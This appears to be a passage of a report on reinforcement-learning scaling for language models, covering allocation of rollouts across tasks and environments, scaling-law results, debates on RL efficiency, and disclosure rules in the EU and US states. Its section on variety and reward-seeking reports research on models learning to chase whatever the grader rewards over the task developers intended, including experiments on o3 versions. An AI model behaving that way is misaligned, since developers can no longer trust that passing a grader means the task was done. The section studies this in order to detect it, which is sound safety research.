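A developer with a fixed number of rollouts can give the model many tasks with a few attempts each, or fewer tasks with more attempts each. Khatri and colleagues tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 attempts per task, adjusting the number of tasks to keep the batch the same size. The performance curves barely changed, though the researchers expected clearer differences in much larger batches.

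In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues studied the same choice over a wider range of budgets. They measured compute in rollouts and divided it into attempts per problem, problems per step and number of steps. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the total budget and then levelled off. For a fixed batch size, they recommend moving from many problems with few attempts each to fewer problems with more attempts each as the budget grows.

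On easy problems, which the base model solved 30–60% of the time, extra attempts made the model more consistent, so that it was less likely to fail on any of several tries. On hard problems, which the base model solved at most once in 16 attempts, extra attempts made the model more likely to find a rare correct answer that it could learn from.

With a small set of problems, the benefit of extra rollouts levelled off sooner because the model overfitted. Its reward in training kept rising while its score on held-out problems fell. More rollouts can make a model worse if the developer has too few problems to spread them across.

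The best number of attempts also depended on the base model and the result the developer wanted to improve. Cheng and colleagues used single-answer maths problems, so their rule may not hold for long agentic rollouts, where each extra attempt takes far more compute.

### Training on 10, 100 and 526 environments

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of environment counts more directly. Its system, Agent World Model, uses a language model to write simulated applications, such as an online shop. Each has a database, ten tasks and an average of about 35 tools. The researchers built 1,000 of these environments and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on sets of 10, 100 and 526.

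Training on ten environments made the model much worse, probably because it overfitted to them. Training on 100 improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it further. With 526 environments, its score on BFCLv3, a test of calling software functions, rose from 54.9 to 64.5. Its score on MCP-Universe, which uses real tools, rose only from 6.2% to 6.7%.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of environments, because the number of tasks also rose. The ten environments had at most 100 tasks, while the 526 environments had 3,315. A full run of 96 steps, with 64 tasks per step and 16 attempts at each task, produces 98,304 rollouts. If all three runs were that long, the model made at least 980 attempts per task in the smallest set and about 30 in the largest. The poor result with ten environments could come from repeating so few tasks.

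The number of environments also matters less than their content in some comparisons. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on EnvScaler's 191 environments scored 29.0% on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, while the model Wang and colleagues trained on 526 environments scored 22.6%. They suggest that EnvScaler's tasks may overlap with that benchmark. But on BFCLv3, the EnvScaler model scored ten points lower than theirs.

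### Varying tasks, environments and attempts separately

He and colleagues addressed this problem by varying one quantity at a time over a 32-fold range, starting from their standard setting. When they varied environments or tasks, they kept the total at about 2 million rollouts, so any improvement in those runs came from variety rather than from more rollouts.

They converted the success rate p into a loss, L = −log p, which falls as the model improves, and fitted it with

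$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

where D is the quantity being varied and L∞ is the loss that remains however large D gets. A larger exponent α means that the model gains more from each increase in D. The table gives the exponents for an 8-billion-parameter model on maths and coding, with their effect on the part of the loss above L∞.

| Quantity increased | Exponent α | Reduction from doubling it | Increase needed to halve this part of the loss |
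|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 5.4 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 14 times |
| Rollouts per pair | 0.11 | 7% | About 550 times |

The last figure is far beyond the range the study tested, but it shows how quickly repeated attempts lose value once a model has made several at each task. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training method and subject that He and colleagues tried. The exponents varied, so the researchers claim only that the order is reliable.

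Adding tasks helped very little when there were few environments. A developer that adds thousands of tasks to a handful of simulated programs may therefore gain less than one would expect from the number of tasks.

The type of environment also mattered. In one software engineering experiment, success on unseen repositories rose from 18.0% to 26.1% when the number of underlying repositories increased from one to eight and the number of environments stayed at 64. The exponent was 0.44 for new worlds, such as repositories or apps, and 0.28 for new structures within a world, such as different tools. The exponent for new tasks was also about 0.28.

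A count of repositories may therefore be more informative than a count of coding tasks. Microsoft's collection has more repositories than the Qwen team's but fewer tasks. It isn't clear which collection would train a better model, because the software experiments used only 11 repositories and their results may not hold for tens of thousands.

Replacing real environments with synthetic ones also hurt performance less than replacing real tasks or rollouts did. He and colleagues kept the total amount of data constant while replacing more and more of the real data with synthetic data. Performance fell 5% below that of real data alone at about 9.4 synthetic environments for each real one, compared with about 3.4 to one for tasks and about 1.4 to one for rollouts.

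New structures cost about 23 times as much per unit as new tasks in this study, so tasks were better value where the two had similar exponents.

He and colleagues tested their laws by using small runs on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to predict the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model at four times the largest budget in the fit. They predicted 51.7%, and the model achieved 51.3%. Using nearly the whole budget for repeated rollouts gave 42.9%. The better allocation had the same effect as using up to 1.7 times as much compute.

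The test was still tiny by frontier standards. Its largest compute budget was about 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the study's own measure, roughly a fourteenth of the estimated compute for a single RL step of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The 14-billion-parameter run was also meant to use 500 distinct environments, but the generator could make only 384, so the rest reused existing structures in new worlds.

### Ord's argument that RL scales poorly

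In October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argued that RL is an expensive way to improve a model compared with letting it think for longer. His argument starts from OpenAI's charts of o1's results on AIME, the mathematics competition:

1. Increasing the compute used for each answer 100-fold raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%.
2. Increasing RL compute 100-fold raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much.
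3. At that rate, RL compute would have to rise 10,000-fold to take the score from 20% to 80%. OpenAI's chart for o3 roughly fits this, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.
4. A tenfold increase in RL therefore brings about the same gain as a threefold increase in inference (the compute used to answer questions), since the square root of ten is about three.

Scaling up RL was still an efficient use of compute at first because RL started with so little. More RL adds compute once, during training, whereas longer answers add compute every time the model is used. Scaling up RL becomes less efficient as it takes a larger share of training compute. The table shows how a tenfold increase in RL compute changes total training compute, assuming pretraining stays the same and there are no other stages.

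| RL compute before the increase, relative to pretraining | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 3.8%, as for R1-Zero | 1.3 times |
| 20%, as for MiniMax M4 | 2.5 times |
| 100%, as xAI's chart implied for Grok 4 | 5.5 times |

Ord thought the leading laboratories were close to the last row. He thought one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 was possible but called that "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". MiniMax's 20% in late 2026 shows that at least one large developer was still some way from the last row.

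The slow gains may come from how little information each rollout provides. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), also by Ord, estimates that a model can learn about 3 bits from each token late in pretraining. A pass-or-fail grade gives at most one bit for a whole rollout, however long it is. For a rollout of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token. A grade gives a full bit only when the model has an even chance of success, and at a success rate of 10% it gives about 0.47 bits on average.

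By this measure, pass-or-fail grades on R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts provided at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte. Yet training on those rollouts turned a base model into a strong reasoner, so the number of bits is a poor guide to their value. Ord accepts that some bits are much more useful than others, and that graders can give partial credit. He suggests that the main drawback of RL may be that models improve mainly on the kinds of task developers choose for it.

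### How far the public comparisons support him

Public comparisons between models can't separate the effect of RL compute from the effects of other changes. OpenAI's o1 and o3 may have differed in their training tasks and methods as well as in the amount of RL. Test settings, such as the number of tokens allowed per answer, also affect the scores. The comparison with GPT-5 is even weaker, because Ord inferred its tenfold increase in RL from the results rather than getting it from OpenAI.

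A developer can let a model think for a long time, keep the correct answers and train the next model on them. The extra inference then becomes part of the training compute, and the next model can benefit from it without repeating it at every use. DeepSeek did something similar when it used R1-Zero's answers to train R1.

The exchange rate between RL and inference may also change as base models improve. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested how pretraining affects RL by training small models to play chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on worked examples, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Their results from 36 combinations of pretraining and RL fit this rule:

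$$R = f(L_{\text{pt}}) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

R is the success rate after RL, L_pt is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute. The first term means that a model with a lower pretraining loss reaches a higher score with the same RL. The second term gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and this gain was larger for models pretrained on more tokens. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

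Shen and colleagues, like Ord, found a roughly constant gain from each tenfold increase, at least before performance levelled off, but the size of that gain depended on pretraining. Ord wrote that pretraining scaling had stalled, whereas OpenAI's record shows much faster improvement from early 2026. If the chess result holds for large language models, the same number of rollouts would now improve OpenAI's models more than it did in 2025.

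The best share of compute for RL also rose with the total budget. According to the fitted rule, it was about 20% of all compute for the 50-million-parameter model and 28% for the 680-million-parameter one. If fine-tuning is ignored, RL compute was therefore about 25% and 39% of pretraining compute. These figures are based on FLOP, so RL's share of GPU time could be much higher.

RL mainly raised the chess models' success rate on the first attempt. It had much less effect on their chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, which extra pretraining often improved more for the same compute. On the hardest puzzles, RL sometimes led the models to good moves they had almost never produced before, but it also reinforced some bad ones.

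The best share of compute to spend on RL may not always rise with the compute budget. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) derived the best division of compute for a simplified mathematical model in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*. In this model, the best RL share could rise over one range of budgets and fall over another, and it was higher when the fine-tuning examples contained more errors.

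The same model helps explain why RL needs a good starting point. If a task requires six correct decisions in a row and an AI model gets each one right half the time, it earns a reward in only 1.6% of rollouts. If it gets each one right 90% of the time, it earns a reward in 53%. A developer with a weak base model could therefore generate many more rollouts than a rival and improve its model less.

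### Would better environments cause a sudden jump?

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that replacing poor early environments with good ones is unlikely to cause the sudden jump in RL's effectiveness that some people expected. He thinks better environments already drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, and that further improvements are needed to keep progress on its existing trend. A forecaster who adds their effect to that trend would therefore count it twice.

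The same reasoning applies to a developer that puts more effort into environments, because that effort has to come from other work that was probably almost as useful. Greenblatt accepts that a sudden jump is possible if companies have neglected environments and the returns are unusually high, but he saw little public evidence for that.

He also roughly estimates that multiplying effective compute by four is worth only about half a year of progress. At that rate, the 1.7-fold gain that He and colleagues found from better allocation would be worth a little over two months, even if it applied to all of a developer's training.

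The main objection is that AI systems can now build environments themselves. One reader of Redwood Research's blog asked why Greenblatt didn't give this more weight, since better models could build better environments and then learn from them. Greenblatt addressed a version of this argument in his post, where he expected AI to help people build environments well before it could build them alone, so the effect should grow gradually. He guessed that models would be able to build high-quality environments mostly by themselves in about three years.

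AI systems were building environments in large numbers within months. Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 environments from just 100 names of popular websites, and the Qwen team's agents built hundreds of thousands of coding tasks. Making good environments is harder. When two AI judges reviewed 100 of Wang and colleagues' environments, one found bugs in 74% and the other in 83%. They judged 14% and 11.5% of the tasks, respectively, impossible to complete.

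Training on those environments also helped mostly with simple tasks. On BFCLv3, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose 26.7 points on the tasks needing the fewest tool calls, but only 1.1 points on those needing the most. Greenblatt's three-year guess was about high-quality environments, so these results don't refute it. The steady rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index also fits his view that better environments sustain the trend rather than break it.

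### Variety and reward-seeking

More varied training may also change how a model pursues its tasks. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 3 December 2026), an Apollo Research paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during RL. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model aims for whatever the grader rewards instead of the task its developers intended.

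Variety could have this effect by making narrow tricks less rewarding. Suppose a model makes 1 million rollouts, spread evenly across its environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn rewards in up to 100,000 rollouts if there are ten environments, but in at most 1,000 rollouts if there are 1,000 environments. A strategy that works everywhere can earn rewards in all 1 million rollouts in both cases, so its advantage over the trick grows with the number of environments. Careful planning would benefit in the same way, which may partly explain why varied environments produce more capable models.

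An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives a similar result, in which reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, if training is varied enough. Training has to be more varied when reward-seeking starts out rarer.

Experiments on real models have given mixed results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader preferred one kind of behaviour and its users or developers preferred another. Versions from later in the run followed the grader's supposed preference more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3 and did not find it.

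Neither experiment directly tests the prediction about variety, because both compared a model before and after more RL. A direct test would be to train copies of the same model with the same compute but different numbers of environments, then measure reward-seeking in each.

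## Why are some figures published and others withheld, and does any law require them?

The main transparency laws in the EU, California and New York do not require developers to publish how many rollouts or environments they used, or how much compute went to RL. RL compute counts toward determining which models these laws cover, but a developer can keep the figure confidential. Developers have therefore chosen what to publish, and their choices have changed over the past decade.

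### From exact game counts to GPT-4

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's DeepMind, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and that a larger version played 29 million in 40 days. DeepMind later reported 44 million training games for the chess version of its successor, AlphaZero. Each game was a rollout in the sense used here, and the three-day total happens to be close to R1-Zero's 5.3 million. DeepMind had no Go product to protect, and the counts were easy to report because the program had one environment, with fixed rules, and one grader, the result of the game.

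In 2022, OpenAI published a similar figure for InstructGPT, a language model that was a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues) reports 256,000 rollouts on about 31,000 distinct prompts.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the stronger reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

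Open-weight developers have since resumed publishing some of the figures. DeepSeek's first report on R1, in January 2025, omitted the step count and batch size needed to calculate R1-Zero's total number of rollouts. The version that *Nature* published in September 2025, after peer review, included both. In the meantime, the DAPO paper complained that OpenAI and DeepSeek had concealed details that others needed to reproduce their results.

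Developers can release a model's weights without publishing its training figures. Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report (Stanford University, 2025). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Microsoft, by contrast, published many of the RL settings for its closed model MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026.

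### What each channel contains

Figures about RL reach the public through several channels, which differ in how far outsiders can check them.

| Channel | Typical information about RL | How far outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Steps, batch size, group size, task counts, GPU-hours | They can test whether the figures agree, but can't see the training logs |
| Launch post | Multiples of an earlier model, charts without units | Hardly at all |
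| System card | Percentages of rollouts that show some behaviour | Hardly at all, though they can repeat some evaluations of the finished model |
| Released code and tasks | Training software, task files, graders | They can count and run what the developer released |
| Press leak | Budgets, contracts, plans | Only against other reports or later company accounts |

A detailed technical report lets readers check its figures against each other. For R1-Zero, two separate sets of figures give the same total number of rollouts. Readers can also find mistakes, such as Microsoft's two conflicting descriptions of its group size. Agreement between figures doesn't prove that a total is true, but a developer that wanted to exaggerate would have to change several figures consistently. Readers can't check a launch post this way if its only figure is "ten times more".

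Released tasks are the easiest to verify, and Prime Intellect has verified several public coding sets. However, a released collection does not show how often the developer's model attempted each task, and neither do the finished weights, which contain no count of training steps.

Leaks can reveal amounts that a company would never announce, but they often describe plans rather than actual spending. For example, Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on environments. Stock-market filings are more reliable because securities law penalises false statements, but Anthropic's filing combines all computing and infrastructure costs into one figure.

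### Reasons for withholding figures

Developers have mainly cited competition as their reason for withholding figures, and this reason is somewhat persuasive for RL. A rival that knows how much RL a successful model needed can avoid spending too little or too much on it. Other developers learned from R1-Zero's figures, for example, how little RL was enough to turn a strong base model into a reasoning model.

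Lists of tasks and environments can reveal more than a total. A large purchase of accounting tasks, for example, would suggest that a developer was planning a product for accountants. Barber and Denain give confidentiality about training priorities as one reason for building environments in-house. This is a good reason to withhold a description of the tasks, but a weak one to withhold the total number of rollouts, because the total does not show what the tasks involve.

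Legal risk also gives companies more reason to withhold details of their data than of their rollouts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) suggests that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. A model writes most of the text in its own rollouts, so a rollout count would be of little use to someone suing over copied books. A developer whose training environments imitate commercial websites or programs might still prefer not to list those environments.

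One company that declined to take part in the index said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company focused on business customers, but that is hard to accept because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers.

### Reasons for publishing them

Publishing can help a developer recruit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company lost little by open-sourcing models and publishing papers, and that researchers find it rewarding when others build on their work. He also thought competitors would eventually catch up even if the company kept its work secret. Publishing can also give a developer a reputation for efficiency, as it did for DeepSeek and MiniMax when they reported low training costs.

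Other researchers need the training settings to reproduce a result. When the DAPO team first applied GRPO to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model scored 30 points on AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47 with the same base model. The team reached 50 only after working out several changes to the method. A full description from DeepSeek might have saved the team much of that work, which is also why a company might withhold one.

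Outside safety researchers can't easily test the prediction that varied training favours reward-seeking on commercial models without knowing how many environments those models trained in. Forecasters also need the figures. When Epoch AI relied on an overestimate of how much RL was used to train R1 in May 2025, DeepSeek had not yet published the settings that would have shown the error.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki judged that the benefits of publishing the company's pretraining record outweighed the help it gave competitors. OpenAI has not published a comparable record for RL.

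### What the transparency index found

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main attempt to measure disclosure across the industry. Its latest edition (Wan et al., December 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024.

The fall in scores overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because the researchers replaced or revised most of the indicators and made several stricter. Also, only seven companies prepared their own reports, compared with 14 the year before, and companies that do so tend to score higher. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

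Seven of the 13 companies listed the capabilities they had specifically tried to improve in post-training, which earned them a point whether or not they said how many tasks or rollouts they had used. About half disclosed the stages of training and the purpose of each, fewer than in earlier editions. None of the 100 indicators is specifically about rollouts, environments or RL compute, so a company could get a perfect score without publishing those figures.

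Companies averaged 26% on the nine compute indicators. IBM and Writer each scored 100%, and the other 11 averaged 12%. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero. DeepSeek came third with 44%, for disclosing its hardware, the length of the final run, its compute provider and how it divides compute internally.

IBM also gave a rough breakdown of the $10 million it spent on its Granite 3 8B model:

- **Data processing:** $4 million
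- **Searches for good training settings:** $2 million
- **Final pretraining run:** $2 million
- **Post-training, including experiments:** $2 million

Post-training and its experiments therefore cost as much as the final pretraining run. IBM's figures don't separate RL from other post-training, or the final post-training run from the experiments. Wan and colleagues counted all the post-training money as research, which makes final training 20% of the total. That share would be higher if they had counted the final post-training run as final training.

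### The EU's rules on documentation

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring figures on RL. According to *Transparency, copyright, security*, by the law firm Kennedys, the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office (the EU's regulator for these models), give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training content. Only the summary is for the general public.

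The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a *Model Documentation Form*, which specifies who may receive each item of documentation. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show that they comply in another way.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
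| Stages and methods of training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total training compute | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Training time | Calendar days and hardware days | A range, such as 1–3 months | No |
| Amount of training data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |

The form has no field for rollouts, environments or RL compute. A developer would probably mention RL in its description of the training stages, which has a recommended length of 400 words. The developer also chooses the unit for the amount of data, so it could report the number of rollouts there, but the form doesn't require it to.

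Regulators receive these items only if the AI Office requests them, and it must explain why and ask only for what is strictly necessary. Annex XI of the Act also mentions "other relevant details related to the training", which might give the AI Office grounds to ask about RL. Confidentiality rules would protect the answer as a trade secret.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2025). Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

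### How the EU counts RL compute

A developer has to estimate its training compute because the Act sets stricter duties for models trained with the most compute. The European Commission's guidelines on this calculation generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. They also count compute used to generate private synthetic data, even if the developer discards the data. If a model generates 100 samples and trains on ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines don't mention RL rollouts by name, but by the same logic, rollouts that Microsoft or a developer using DAPO generates and drops should count too.

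The guidelines exclude evaluations, failed experiments and the training of reward models from the count, so most of the RL development hours for Olmo 3 would probably not be included.

They also exclude the training of a "parent" model used for distillation, which could leave out most of the RL behind some recent models. Read literally, they would count Kimi K3's final distillation but not the RL that produced the nine models Moonshot distilled. If Moonshot had instead averaged those models' weights, the RL would have counted. Two developers that did the same amount of RL could therefore report quite different totals.

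The guidelines allow an error of 30% in the reported total. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 20 for RL, the ratio that MiniMax reported for M4. The developer could report an estimate of 100, because the true total of 120 is within 30% of it. The AI Office could not tell from that figure alone whether the developer had done any RL. For some language models, the guidelines also suggest a formula of six operations per parameter per training token, which leaves out the compute used to generate rollouts. Applied to RL, this formula would give three-quarters of the estimate from the rule used earlier to convert rollouts into compute.

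The guidelines make figures easier to compare in one respect, by requiring every operation to count equally, whatever its numerical precision. MiniMax would therefore have to count a four-bit operation as a full one.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes later fine-tuning and RL as well as the original training run. RL can therefore bring a model under the law. For example, a model pretrained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would be below the threshold, but RL using 20% as many operations would raise the total to 1.08 × 10²⁶.

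The developer does not have to publish that total or its RL component. When it releases a model, it must publish a transparency report covering details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments. They may remove trade secrets from what they publish. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a developer that already gives this information in a system card or model card complies with the requirement, so it does not need to add RL figures.

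Large developers also send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. These assessments cover risk, not the amount of training. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its own safety framework. An exaggerated rollout count in a launch post would not obviously fall into either category.

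New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also counts RL toward a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The original version also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the legislature removed this provision when it aligned the definition with California's. All developers covered by the act will have to produce a transparency report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Because New York followed California's approach so closely, its reports are unlikely to include RL figures that California's leave out.

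Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Depending on the audit's scope, an auditor might see training records that the public can't.

### Proposals for better reporting

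Morrison and colleagues recommend that developers report the cost of every training stage, including post-training and the generation of synthetic data. They also want developers to include experiments and failed runs, or at least to give a multiplier, such as "development cost five times as much as the final runs". They cite their own accounts for Olmo 3 as proof that detailed reporting is practical. That example doesn't address the concern that reporting helps competitors, since the Allen Institute for AI publishes its methods anyway. A company with that concern could more easily accept the multiplier, which reveals neither the total cost nor the training tasks.

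Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, propose dividing RL compute into three parts:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{generation}} + C_{\text{updates}} + C_{\text{grading}}$$

Researchers trained small Qwen models on mathematics with fixed compute budgets. With simple rule-based graders, the best runs used about 72% of the compute for updates. When a second AI model graded the reasoning, the best share for updates was about 44%, partly because running the grader used some of the budget. The experiments used few random seeds and models of at most 7 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for frontier models. The results still show that runs with the same total compute can divide it very differently.

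Separate compute figures for generation and updates would also help outsiders estimate rollouts. Suppose the developer of a model with 42 billion active parameters, the size of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, reports 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for generation and 8.1 × 10²⁰ for updates. If we ignore attention, the same conversion rule gives the number of tokens.

- **Tokens generated:** 5.4 × 10²⁰ / (2 × 42 billion) = 6.4 billion
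- **Tokens used for updates:** 8.1 × 10²⁰ / (6 × 42 billion) = 3.2 billion

The developer must have discarded about half of what the model generated. If rollouts averaged 128,000 tokens, the model generated about 50,000 rollouts and was trained on 25,000. Someone who knew only the combined total of 1.35 × 10²¹ FLOP and assumed no discards would estimate about 31,000 rollouts, which is too low for the number generated and too high for the number used in training.

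Xiaomi already publishes this kind of split, measured in money. The shares would differ if measured in FLOP, so developers would have to state the unit. Neither proposal covers the number of tasks or environments, which developers could report separately, as He and colleagues do.
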